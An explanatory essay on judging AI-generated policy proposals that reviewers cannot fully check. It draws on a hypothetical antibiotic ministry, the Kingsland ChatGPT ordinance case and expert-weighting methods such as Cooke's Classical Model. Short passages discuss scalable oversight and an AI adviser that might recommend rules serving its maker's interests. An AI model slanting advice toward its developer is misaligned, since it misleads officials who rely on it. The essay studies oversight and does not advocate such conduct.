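# Overseeing AI-generated policy proposals that no one can fully evaluate

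## The problem and what reviewers can still check

The problem is how an institution should judge an AI system's policy proposal when neither its officials nor the experts they consult can fully follow the reasoning. Ministers have long acted on advice they could not check themselves, but other experts, such as epidemiologists or economists, could check it for them. That safeguard is lost if an AI system reasons well beyond the ability of its human reviewers. Ideas about what might replace it come from research on expert judgment, forecasting and AI safety.

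In a hypothetical country, 10,000 people a year die of infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The health ministry asks an AI adviser for new national rules on antibiotic use. The adviser returns a complete set of rules, a computer model of how resistance spreads, and several hundred pages of supporting argument. It predicts that the rules will reduce yearly deaths to 7,000 within five years.

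The ministry's reviewers are competent. They can read the rules, look for conflicts with existing law and notice a dose that no pharmacist would dispense. But they cannot follow the model well enough to say why it yields 7,000 deaths and not 9,500. They also cannot list the alternatives that the adviser rejected, so they do not know whether a milder version would have saved nearly as many people. And they cannot see what the adviser left out, perhaps a farming practice or a group of patients who would go without treatment. These omissions may be the most serious problem, because reviewers can only test claims that appear on the page.

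### Why a proof is easier to accept than a policy

AI work can be trustworthy even when it is hard to follow. In late November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026) settled a question that had been open for decades in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that joins every point of a network, such as the least cable that will connect every town in a region. Their method always finds it, without random choices, in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. Earlier methods came very close to that speed or reached it only by using random choices. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own work was to verify those ideas, then simplify and clarify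 them.

Anyone else could then build on the proof. Within days Reza Bosagh Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, adapted part of it to show that fewer than 5.824 cost comparisons per link always suffice, down from 944 in a paper of 27 November. He also proved that some networks require more than 1.641 per link and supplied small programs that check his arithmetic. He too had used AI in developing the arguments.

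Mathematicians can even check a proof they do not understand. In October OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns which problems stay hard for computers even when an approximate answer will do. Aaronson (2026) reported the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that almost no human had understood any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward the conjecture for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. But the paper came with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer program check every step of a proof against fixed rules, without anyone having to understand why the proof works. People still have to read the theorem and make sure it is the one they wanted, but that takes far less work than reading the proof.

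No proof checker like Lean can verify the antibiotic rules. A program could confirm that the figure of 7,000 follows from the adviser's model and its assumptions. But checking whether those assumptions hold in the country's hospitals requires slow observation, and the ministry has to decide now about deaths five years away.

Even after five years, the result will be hard to interpret. If deaths do fall to 7,000, the cause may be a new drug or a change in what doctors write on death certificates, and there is no identical country that kept the old rules to compare against. If deaths stay at 10,000 but would have risen to 13,000 without the new rules, the policy will look like a failure even though it is saving 3,000 lives a year.

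People also disagree about what the rules are for. Mathematicians agree on what they are trying to prove before anyone checks the proof, but a ministry may still be arguing about its goal on the day it votes. Tighter prescribing makes some patients wait for a test result while an ordinary infection gets worse. Reviewers who agree on every forecast may still disagree about how much of that harm to accept in exchange for 3,000 fewer deaths, because the answer depends on their values.

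### The argument, the effects and the adviser

If nobody can check the whole proposal, it matters whether a reviewer claims to have judged the argument for the rules, the effects the rules would have, or the reliability of the adviser that proposed them.

Judging the argument means asking whether its premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. Peer reviewers do this for scientific papers, and officials with a legal duty to give reasons need something like it. The ministry's reviewers can do only part of this. A microbiologist can use hospital data to check a single premise, such as that resistance to a certain drug declines once doctors stop prescribing it, but she cannot say how much of the predicted drop in deaths depends on that premise.

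Judging a proposal's effects is a narrower task, such as estimating how many people will die of resistant infections in the fifth year if the ministry adopts the rules and how many if it does not. A specialist can give sensible probabilities for these outcomes without understanding the adviser's model, which is why a panel of experts can still contribute. If she has watched four earlier prescribing reforms cut deaths by a few per cent each, she has grounds to doubt that this one will cut them by 30 per cent, whatever the model contains. But her experience could mislead her if the plan works through a mechanism that none of the earlier reforms used.

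Reviewers can also evaluate the adviser rather than the proposal, by checking how its earlier predictions turned out, who built it, and who gains if the ministry agrees. Patients choose surgeons in much this way. But a track record is useful only to the extent that past cases resemble the new one. Accurate predictions of next month's hospital admissions are little evidence that a system can predict resistance five years out.

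These judgments don't always agree. A policy may work even if the argument for it is bad, and a dependable adviser will sometimes be wrong. A valid derivation from a false premise gives no reason to expect the policy to work. So the ministry learns little from a reviewer who calls the proposal "convincing" without saying which judgment she means.

### How officials review AI drafts today

Current practice is far from such distinctions. The most detailed record comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), reporter Steven Hsieh asked more than 120 local governments for the chatbot sessions behind their laws. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, handed over all 1,974 sessions in his free ChatGPT account, dating from November 2023 to September 2026.

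In December 2025, Spell wanted rules for data centers. He found regulations that another Georgia county had proposed and told ChatGPT to rewrite them as a Kingsland ordinance, which it drafted in under a minute. ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the document, including its standards for water and noise. Less than three months later, the city council passed it 3–0, and one member praised whoever had put it together.

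The ordinance named a zoning district that Kingsland reportedly does not have (Downing, 2026, *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*). The city's water superintendent did not recognise one of its water fees and called another a mistake. Spell also skipped the public hearing that state law requires for a zoning decision (Wilkins, 2026, *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT*). The council later rescinded the ordinance.

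Other texts reached the council's agenda after ChatGPT sessions as short as three minutes, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), a summary of Hsieh's findings. The council passed an anti-discrimination policy four days after ChatGPT wrote it from a single prompt, with only the contact details changed. Spell told Hsieh that every ordinance receives human review and that the city will use ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing. Nobody told the council before its votes that a chatbot had drafted the texts.

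Nobody knows how common this is. Kingsland stands out because its manager answered the request in full, while a handful of other governments sent Transformer screenshots of a few sessions and many were still searching. In Washington state, two public broadcasters obtained ChatGPT logs from several cities, and most of what they found was mundane. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) lists debugging code, formatting spreadsheets and softening the tone of emails. Little prevents other governments from using the Kingsland method. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* found that no regulation limits the use of AI to write laws or requires a human drafter.

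The US House of Representatives does have specialist reviewers in its Office of Legislative Counsel, which turns members' ideas into statutory language, but they are struggling. Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (2026), based on interviews with eight current and former officials, describes a flood of AI-generated proposals, many full of errors. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) relays a remark by a person who has advised the office on AI, who said that its lawyers spend longer repairing AI drafts than they would writing the bills from scratch. That is one anonymous person's impression, and nobody seems to have measured the difference.

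Stan summarises testimony by the office's head, Warren Burke, which gives better figures for its total load. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024 the office prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as members introduced. That would be about 390 bills for each of the 78 attorneys who worked there in 2025, not counting 21,484 amendments. The attorneys' average experience has fallen by 22 per cent since the Congress of 2019 and 2020. Gizmodo's *It's Absolutely Terrifying* reports that requests in 2025 were 72 per cent higher than two years earlier. These figures don't separate AI drafts from human ones, and AI is probably not the only cause of the strain. Chatbots have made bills easier to write, but the office was already short of experienced people to read them. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) places the problem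 within a decades-long loss of expertise in Congress.

In both cases, people failed to review text they could have understood. One call to the water superintendent would have exposed the fees, and a House lawyer with enough time can fix a bad bill. But the ministry could spend any number of hours and phone calls on the antibiotic proposal and still not know whether to believe the figure of 7,000.

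### From trust to measurement

Carl Shulman, who researches how advanced AI could change society, described this harder problem on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He expects AI to give very good policy advice eventually, but he worries about the period before then, when governments may badly want help with urgent decisions, including decisions about AI itself. He asks what procedure would let governments know "they can trust that advice in high-stakes situations". His example is an official who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and receives a recommendation that suits OpenAI very well. The recommendation might be correct, but the official would have reason to doubt it. The health ministry would be in the same position if the company that made its AI adviser also sold the rapid tests that the new rules require.

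The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put to Shulman the sceptic's case that some social questions might have no knowable answer until someone runs the experiment, however intelligent the adviser. Shulman replied that some people forecast such things better than others, which could not happen if there were nothing to know. He thinks that with fine enough measures of ability, one would often find that the most capable experts roughly agree, and that politicians have trouble telling who those experts are. This only partly answers the objection, because skill at forecasting next year's infections does not show that anyone can forecast the effect of an untried policy over five years. But his reply does suggest that a ministry can measure how good its judges are before it relies on them.

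The *panel* is the group of people, sometimes joined by AI models, who give probability judgments about the proposal. A *target question* is one that the ministry needs answered but whose answer nobody yet knows, such as the number of deaths in the fifth year under the new rules. A *seed question* comes from the same field, but the organisers know its answer or soon will. For example, they might ask how many resistant bloodstream infections hospitals recorded last quarter, just before the ministry publishes the count. Answers to seed questions show how far to trust each member on the target questions, and Roger Cooke's Classical Model turns these answers into weights for the members' judgments.

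Panel members often answer in *quantiles*. A quantile is a value with a stated share of the probability below it. Suppose a member's 5, 50 and 95 per cent quantiles for deaths are 6,500, 8,800 and 10,500. She thinks there is one chance in twenty that deaths will be below 6,500, an even chance that they will be below 8,800, and one chance in twenty that they will exceed 10,500. The adviser's 7,000 is within her range but near the bottom.

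*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Over twenty seed questions, the true answer should fall between this member's outer quantiles about eighteen times. If it does so only eleven times, she is overconfident. But very wide ranges make a high hit rate easy to get. A colleague who puts the deaths between 1,000 and 40,000, and gives similarly wide ranges on every other question, will seldom miss, but those ranges tell us little. We therefore also need to measure *informativeness*, which is how narrow a person's ranges are compared with a flat spread over all plausible values.

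A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring forecasts under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. Not every reasonable-looking rule has this property. Say a member believes there is a 70 per cent chance that deaths will fall below 9,000. Count the outcome as 1 if they do and 0 if they do not, and let her penalty be the gap between the outcome and the probability she states. By her own lights, an honest 0.7 then costs 0.42 on average, while a pretence of certainty costs only 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration. If the organisers square the gap, honesty costs 0.21 and false certainty still costs 0.30. In general, for a belief *q* and a stated probability *p*, the expected squared penalty is

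$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

The last term, *scalable oversight*, comes from AI safety. It covers methods by which weaker judges supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, for example by having a second AI system look for flaws in the first one's argument. The ministry's panel is a weaker judge in this sense. Its members may do very well on the seed questions and still understand resistance far less than the adviser does.

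## Turning a proposal into questions that have answers

Panel members can put probabilities on specific events but not on several hundred pages of argument, so the organisers have to break the adviser's proposal into target questions before the panel starts work. If those questions are badly chosen, even an excellent panel's work will be wasted.

They begin by identifying the claims the recommendation depends on. Suppose the adviser's summary is that stricter prescribing will cut deaths from resistant infections to 7,000 within five years, without significant harm to other patients and at an acceptable cost. That summary contains at least four claims: doctors will prescribe fewer antibiotics, deaths will fall as a result, patients who wait for treatment will come to little harm, and the cost will be worth it.

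The last claim is a value judgment, so the panel should estimate the cost and leave the judgment to ministers. The word "significant" also involves a value judgment, because two members may both expect 400 extra hospital admissions but disagree about whether that is significant. The organisers should therefore ask members how many extra admissions they expect.

Each remaining claim needs a measure and a date. "Deaths from resistant infections" could mean deaths that a doctor recorded that way on the certificate, or a statistical estimate that includes untested patients. The organisers should name the register they will use, commit to today's coding rules and say which twelve months count as year five. Forecasting websites employ professional question writers and still have to annul questions because of unclear wording.

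The organisers also need questions about side effects that the adviser did not mention. They can look for these effects by listing everyone the rules would force to change what they do, and asking what each might do instead. Doctors barred from prescribing one drug may switch to a stronger one, and farmers may buy antibiotics abroad. The ministry's reviewers worry most about patients who develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while they wait for a test result.

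After this work the ministry might have five target questions:

1. Assume that the ministry puts the rules into force on 1 January, whatever else is happening. How many deaths from resistant infections will the national register record in the fifth year?
2. Assume instead that the ministry keeps the present rules for all five years, whatever happens. How many such deaths will the register record in the same year?
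3. What is the chance that the rules would avert more than 1,000 deaths in year five?
4. How many extra patients would hospitals admit with sepsis in year two because of the rules?
5. If the rules are in force, what is the chance that doctors will write at least 20 per cent fewer antibiotic prescriptions in year two than they do now?

The ministry set the threshold at 1,000 because it decided that the rules would not be worth their burdens if they saved fewer lives.

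The organisers have to ask the panel directly about the difference in deaths, because the two death counts are not enough to work out the chance of averting 1,000 deaths. Say a member expects 8,800 deaths with the rules and 10,000 without them, and her uncertainty about each figure follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,200. If the two uncertainties were unrelated, the rules would have a 24 per cent chance of increasing deaths and a 55 per cent chance of averting more than 1,000. But most of what makes her unsure, such as the arrival of a new resistant strain, would push both figures in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.9, the chance that the rules increase deaths falls to about 1 per cent, and the chance that they avert more than 1,000 rises to 65 per cent.

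It would also be a mistake just to ask how many people will die in year five. If the panel forecasts 13,000, the ministry may adopt the rules and prevent those deaths. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) treats a forecast as correct if it still holds after people have reacted to it, and notes that sometimes no such forecast exists. The panel can avoid this problem by forecasting deaths separately under each option.

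### Finding the questions that would change a view

The question about the number of prescriptions is on the list only because its answer will arrive three years before the final death count and should change what people expect that count to be. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how forecasts can improve decisions, has a method for finding such early signs, called *conditional trees*. An expert starts from a distant outcome and names an earlier event that would change her forecast of it, whether or not the event would cause the outcome. She then says how likely the event is and what her new forecast would be if it happened.

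McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used the method to ask whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate forecasting, for about an hour each. Interviewees named events, typically for 2030, 2050 and 2070, that they thought at least 10 per cent likely and that would shift their view. The interviews yielded 75 questions, and a separate team of writers worked out the exact conditions for most of them. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers then collected fuller ratings for 13 of the questions and for ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms.

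The ratings take into account both how likely an event is and how far it would move the forecast. If *U* is the distant outcome and *c* the earlier event, the rating is the share of the uncertainty about *U* that learning about *c* would remove on average:

$$1-\frac{P(c)\,H(U\mid c)+P(\text{not }c)\,H(U\mid\text{not }c)}{H(U)}.$$

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the answer is certain and largest when the chances are even. For a probability *p* it equals $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$.

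Suppose a member of the ministry's panel thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the rules would avert more than 1,000 deaths. She would raise this to 70 per cent if prescriptions fell by a fifth and lower it to 10 per cent if they did not, and she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. Learning whether prescriptions fell by a fifth would, on average, remove about 30 per cent of her uncertainty. A court ruling that struck down the rules would remove all of it, but if she gives that only a 2 per cent chance, learning whether it happens would remove about 1.5 per cent on average.

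In the AI study, the interview questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions for the same date (p = .025). For 2050 to 2070 they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The interviews' advantage is unsurprising, because platforms don't choose questions for what they reveal about some other outcome. Even the best question removed only 6.3 per cent of the uncertainty on average.

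Many of the top ratings also depended on one person. The leading question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like bank accounts or elections. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5 per cent chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent, and that answer accounts for most of the question's average rating. These ratings measure how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody can yet check whether they would be right to do so.

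The experts and the superforecasters also disagreed about which questions would be informative. Experts gave their highest rating, 14.7 per cent, to a question about whether the world in 2070 would still lack a highly capable AI system with good results on safety tests. Superforecasters rated it at 0.37 per cent. A ministry that interviewed only supporters of strict prescribing might therefore miss the evidence that would persuade everyone else. It could interview both sides if it kept the interviews short and wrote only one or two questions from each, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest for future work.

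### Why two conditional forecasts do not give the effect

The first two questions on the ministry's list include the phrases "whatever else is happening" and "whatever happens". Without these phrases, the gap between the two answers could be badly misleading.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) use an example from the COVID-19 pandemic to show why the difference between two conditional forecasts may not measure a policy's effect. Suppose forecasters estimate the American death toll if the government requires masks for at least three months, and again if it does not. A government is more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a mandate would suggest that the epidemic had become severe. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may therefore still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

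The same thing could happen with antibiotics. In the table below, the rules save 1,000 lives whether or not a dangerous new strain spreads, and the strain has an even chance of spreading. The ministry is much more likely to adopt the rules if the strain spreads.

| | Deaths with the rules | Deaths without them | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous strain spreads | 13,000 | 14,000 | 80% |
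| It does not spread | 7,000 | 8,000 | 20% |

If we learn only that the ministry adopted the rules, there is an 80 per cent chance that the strain is spreading, and we should expect 11,800 deaths, compared with 9,200 if we learn that it did not adopt them. Both forecasts are correct, but a minister who subtracted one from the other would wrongly conclude that the rules kill 2,600 people a year.

Karger and colleagues' remedy is to have forecasters assume that the government adopts the policy immediately and that nothing else changes in the short run, so they don't have to ask what crisis led to the decision. If the policy started a year later, they would have to consider every way the epidemic might develop in the meantime.

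The forecast without the policy also needs careful wording. Karger and colleagues compare immediate adoption with an ordinary forecast, which they note includes some chance that the government will adopt the policy later. That comparison suits a ministry choosing between acting now and waiting. To measure the full effect of the rules, the ministry needs a forecast that assumes it never adopts them. But members might reason that a ministry would go five years without the rules only if resistance stayed mild, so the question has to rule out that inference explicitly.

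*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), by the blogger Dynomight, argues that promising to follow the forecasts and nothing else does not solve the problem. Futarchy is the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to let betting markets guide policy. In Dynomight's example, traders bet on whether each of two coins will land heads. The organisers flip only the coin with the higher price, and everyone who bet on the other gets a refund. You know that coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, and you think there is a 59 per cent chance that it always lands heads. Coin A is the better choice, but you may still bid more for B, because if other traders find out that B always lands tails, its price will drop and you will get your money back.

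This reasoning fails for a trader whose own bid decides which coin the organisers flip, because she can't count on someone else knowing better. The market may therefore still choose well, but its prices would not be the honest estimates of each coin's chances that the ministry needs.

### When forecasts decide which option is taken

Careful wording makes clear what members should forecast, but it doesn't give them a reason to be honest. If the ministry adopts the rules, nobody will see how many people would have died without them, so the ministry can score only the forecasts for the option it chose. When the forecasts determine that choice, members can exploit the fact that forecasts for the rejected option are never scored.

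In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. Current forecasts give developer A a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80 per cent chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70 per cent. The manager pays experts only for improving the forecast for the developer she hires. If the expert is honest, she hires B and he earns nothing. If he pretends that B's chance is below 70 per cent, she hires A, the weaker developer, and he can expect to be paid for correcting A's forecast.

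Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the manager always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can ensure that each expert in such a market does best by being honest.

A panel can have the same problem even without a market. Under the squared penalty described earlier, an honest member who gives an event probability *q* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.25 for an even chance and 0.09 for a 90 per cent chance. If she can predict events much better under the present rules than under the new ones, she expects a smaller penalty if the ministry keeps the present rules. She can make that more likely by forecasting worse results under the new rules than she really expects.

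Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how to remove this incentive. The ministry gives every option some chance of being chosen, however small, and then draws lots. It scores the forecasts for the chosen option with a proper scoring rule and divides each score by the probability that the option had of being chosen. If option *a* has probability *d<sub>a</sub>* and a member expects a score of *S<sub>a</sub>* on it before the division, her expected total is

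$$\sum_a d_a\cdot\frac{S_a}{d_a}=\sum_a S_a.$$

The probabilities cancel, so she gains nothing by steering the choice and does best by being honest about every option. The paper compares the ministry to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for the whole exam if he might mark any question and gives more weight to the ones he is less likely to pick. If an option has no chance of being chosen, members have no reason to forecast it accurately.

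Suppose the ministry gives the new rules a 98 per cent chance and the present rules 2 per cent. If the draw selects the new rules, the ministry multiplies each score by about 1.02. If it selects the present rules, the ministry multiplies each score by 50, so a forecast that would normally earn a bonus of $200 earns $10,000. The bill the ministry must be ready to pay grows without limit as it lowers the chance of the option it likes less. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking experts to forecast a stand-in measure instead, so that the decision-maker can choose the best option without a random draw.

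The lottery would also solve the mask-mandate problem, because a random draw does not depend on how fast resistance is spreading. But a ministry may well refuse to hold one. If the rules would avert 1,500 deaths a year, a 2 per cent chance of rejecting them means 30 more deaths a year on average, and an unlucky draw means all 1,500. The minister would then have to tell parliament that she had turned down the better policy to keep her forecasters honest. She would be tempted to ignore the draw, and if panel members expected her to, the lottery would no longer give them a reason to be honest. Chen and colleagues admit that it is "simply not credible behavior" for a manager to risk hiring the slower developer.

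They also show that a decision-maker can get an honest recommendation from a single expert without drawing lots, by aligning the expert's reward with its own preferences. But the ministry already has a recommendation that it cannot check, and it wants probabilities from the panel. It could instead weight members by their answers to seed questions, which do not depend on the decision, or use reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the median forecast of a separate skilled group. Neither method would stop a member from skewing her forecasts because her laboratory stands to gain from the new rules.

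### What the list leaves out

A panel can answer only the questions that someone thought to ask. The ministry's panel could do very well on all five and still miss a serious flaw in the rules, because none of the questions is about farms or about whether a milder version would save nearly as many people.

Even a large and interested crowd can leave gaps in the questions it asks. When McCaslin and colleagues sorted 265 AI questions from forecasting platforms by topic, harms caused by AI made up 7 per cent of the labels, compared with 20 per cent for the questions from their interviews. The interviews also produced 31 ideas about whether AI systems would do what their developers intend. One team member judged that existing questions fully or mostly covered only two.

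The ministry's list of questions is especially likely to have gaps if the organisers base it on the adviser's summary, because the adviser then decides what the panel looks at. The organisers can reduce that risk by asking people to write questions before they read the proposal, including people the ministry rarely consults, such as vets and care-home nurses. A vet would probably ask about farms. But if the rules would do harm in a way that only the adviser understands, nobody will know to ask about it.

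## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Once the ministry has its target questions, it must decide how much each panel member's answers should count. Reputation may be a poor guide, because even a famous microbiologist may misjudge how much she doesn't know. The Classical Model uses seed questions to test how well experts judge the limits of their own knowledge. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, published the method in 1991, and researchers have since used it on problems such as sea-level rise from melting ice sheets, volcanic hazards and food-borne disease.

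For each seed question, a member states her 5, 50 and 95 per cent quantiles. Suppose the question is how many resistant bloodstream infections hospitals recorded last quarter, and she answers 650, 880 and 1,050. Her answers create four bins: up to 650, from 650 to 880, from 880 to 1,050, and above 1,050. She has given the true number a 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent chance, respectively, of being in these bins. If the ministry then publishes a count of 960, the true number is in the third bin.

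One answer is almost no evidence of how well calibrated a member is. But over 20 seed questions, if she is well calibrated, about one true value should fall in her lowest bin, nine in each of the two middle bins and one in the highest.

### The calibration score

The Classical Model measures how far a member's results depart from that pattern. Let *N* be the number of seed questions, *s* the shares of truths that landed in her four bins, and *p* the shares she promised, which are 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The test statistic is

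$$2N\,I(s;p)=2N\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

*I*(*s*;*p*) is the *relative information* of *s* with respect to *p*. It is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows as they differ more. To calculate the statistic by hand, you multiply the number of truths in each bin by the logarithm of the ratio of that number to the expected number, then add the four results and double the total. An empty bin adds zero.

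Even a perfectly calibrated member will rarely match the pattern exactly, so the score has to allow for luck. If she is calibrated and the seed questions are independent, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (because any three of the shares determine the fourth). Her *calibration score* is the probability that a draw from this distribution would be at least as large as her statistic. This p-value estimates how often a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly by chance, not the probability that she is calibrated.

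If expert B's 20 truths fall five to a bin, half of them lie outside the ranges that she said had a 90 per cent chance of containing them. Each outer bin contributes 5 ln 5, or 8.05, and each middle bin 5 ln(5/9), or −2.94. The four contributions add up to 10.2, so the statistic is 20.4 and the score is 0.00014. A calibrated expert would score that low about once in 7,000 attempts.

Like overconfidence, biased medians and overly wide ranges lower the score. If a member's ranges contain 18 of the 20 true values, as they should, but her median is too high on all 18, her counts are 1, 18, 0 and 1. She scores 0.000016, even lower than B. A member whose ranges are so wide that they contain every true value, and whose medians are too high on half the questions, has counts of 0, 10, 10 and 0 and scores 0.24.

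The chi-square approximation is poor when there are few seed questions. Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that nobody can score 1 on ten questions, because a perfect result would need half of a true answer in each outer bin. The best possible score on ten questions is 0.83, and a score of 1 requires at least 20. Ten is the usual number. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, describes it as a compromise that can detect only gross differences between experts but doesn't take too much of their time.

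More questions also make the test harsher. If B had answered only ten questions and missed in the same proportions, she would have scored 0.017, more than a hundred times her actual score. Analysts who compare experts from different panels therefore use the smaller panel's *N* in the formula for everyone. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that a calibrated expert can look badly calibrated when the seed questions are related, which violates the assumption of independence.

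### The information score

The second score measures informativeness. The organisers first choose a range of plausible values for each question. They take the smallest interval that contains every member's quantiles and the true answer, and extend it by 10 per cent of its width at each end. If the lowest quantile anyone gives for the bloodstream infections is 500 and the highest is 1,500, the range runs from 400 to 1,600.

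They then compare each member's probabilities with a flat spread over that range. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the range that bin *i* covers, her information score for the question is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}.$$

The member who answered 650, 880 and 1,050 scores 0.72, because her bins cover 21, 19, 14 and 46 per cent of the range. If she had moved her outer quantiles halfway towards her median, to 765 and 965, she would have scored 1.32. Someone whose bins match the flat spread scores zero. The organisers average these scores over all the seed questions, and they usually measure the range on a logarithmic scale when plausible answers differ by factors of thousands.

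A high information score usually means narrow ranges, but not always. Hanea and Nane compare two experts who estimate a percentage on a scale from 0 to 100. One gives quantiles of 40, 50 and 60, and the other gives 15, 17 and 75. The second range is three times as wide, but both experts score about 1.15 because the second puts 45 per cent of the probability between 15 and 17.

This score barely depends on the true answers. A member can raise her score by moving her quantiles closer together, whether or not she knows more than her colleagues.

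### From scores to weights

A member's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her information score. If her calibration score is below a cut-off, written *α*, her weight is zero. In symbols, with *C* for calibration and *I* for information,

$$w\propto\begin{cases}C\times I & \text{if } C\ge\alpha,\\ 0 & \text{if } C<\alpha.\end{cases}$$

The organisers then scale the weights so that they add up to 100 per cent. The table gives the results for B and two other members, before any cut-off.

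| Expert | Truths in each bin | Statistic | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 53% |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.4 | 0.00014 | 2.5 | 0.00035 | 0.02% |
| C | 2, 9, 7, 2 | 2.03 | 0.57 | 1.5 | 0.85 | 47% |

B gives by far the most precise answers but has almost no influence. To match A's weight, she would need an information score of about 7,000. Hanea and Nane looked at 322 experts from studies before 2006 and found none with a score above 3.81.

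Cooke designed the method so that calibration mostly determines an expert's weight, and informativeness mainly separates experts whose calibration is similar. Within a panel, he notes, information scores typically differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by several powers of ten. An overconfident expert therefore cannot make up for her misses by giving narrow ranges. Poor calibration is common, and 73 per cent of those 322 experts had calibration scores below 0.05.

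However, luck can change the weights a good deal. If one true value had fallen in C's bin just above the median instead of her lowest bin, her calibration score would have been 0.83, and she would have had 56 per cent of the weight to A's 44. Hanea and Nane warn against treating such differences in calibration as meaningful, but the formula multiplies the scores without adjustment. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) reports that removing one of ten seed questions can easily change the calibration score of the whole weighted panel by a factor of two or three.

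The organisers usually choose the cut-off by trial. They start with all the members and remove them one at a time, lowest calibration score first, until one is left. At each step they use the weights to combine the remaining members' distributions into a pool, and score the pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert. They keep the pool with the highest product of calibration and information scores.

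In the example, dropping B changes almost nothing, so the choice is between pooling A with C and using A alone. Suppose the pool of A and C has a calibration score of 0.97 and an information score of 1.1. The product of the two scores is 1.07, compared with 0.97 for A alone, so C stays.

This procedure often leaves only one or two experts with any weight, which may be hard to explain to the others. The organisers can instead fix the cut-off at, say, 0.05 or 0.01, or set it so low that every expert gets some weight. Experts with no weight still affect the result, because their quantiles help set the range of plausible values. In a study of ice sheets that Hanea and Nane re-examined, removing one zero-weight expert from the panel lowered the pool's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

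### Does honesty earn the most weight?

Clemen (2008) asked in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* whether the weights give experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly for each question, as a proper scoring rule would. Calleo counts Clemen among the critics who have pointed out that the calibration score is not proper.

A member can raise her calibration score by lying. For example, she could answer one of the 20 seed questions with quantiles in the millions, so that the truth is certain to fall below them all, and another with quantiles near zero, so that the truth is certain to lie above them. On the other 18, she gives her honest median but widens the range until it is certain to contain the truth. Her outer bins will then contain exactly one truth each, and only the split between the middle bins is left to chance.

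The cheat's calibration score will average about 0.81, although none of her 20 answers states what she believes. An honest and perfectly calibrated colleague will average only about 0.43, because chance affects all four of the colleague's counts. The cheat's wide ranges would lower her information score and might cancel her gain, and the organisers would surely notice an estimate of two million infections. But under a proper scoring rule, she would gain nothing by cheating.

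Cooke replies that the full weight, including the cut-off, is *asymptotically strictly proper*, which means that as the number of seed questions grows without limit, only honesty earns the best expected score. Honesty here concerns averages over the whole set of questions. An expert who states 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent is honest if she expects the truths to fall in her bins in those proportions.

The long run matters because a miscalibrated member's score falls towards zero as questions are added. Suppose a member's ranges catch 80 per cent of the true values when they should catch 90, with the misses split evenly between the two ends. If her counts match those proportions exactly, she scores 0.62 on 20 questions, 0.03 on 100 and 0.0005 on 200. A calibrated member's score averages about 0.5 however many questions there are. With enough questions, no limited gain in informativeness can make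 up for stating the wrong probabilities.

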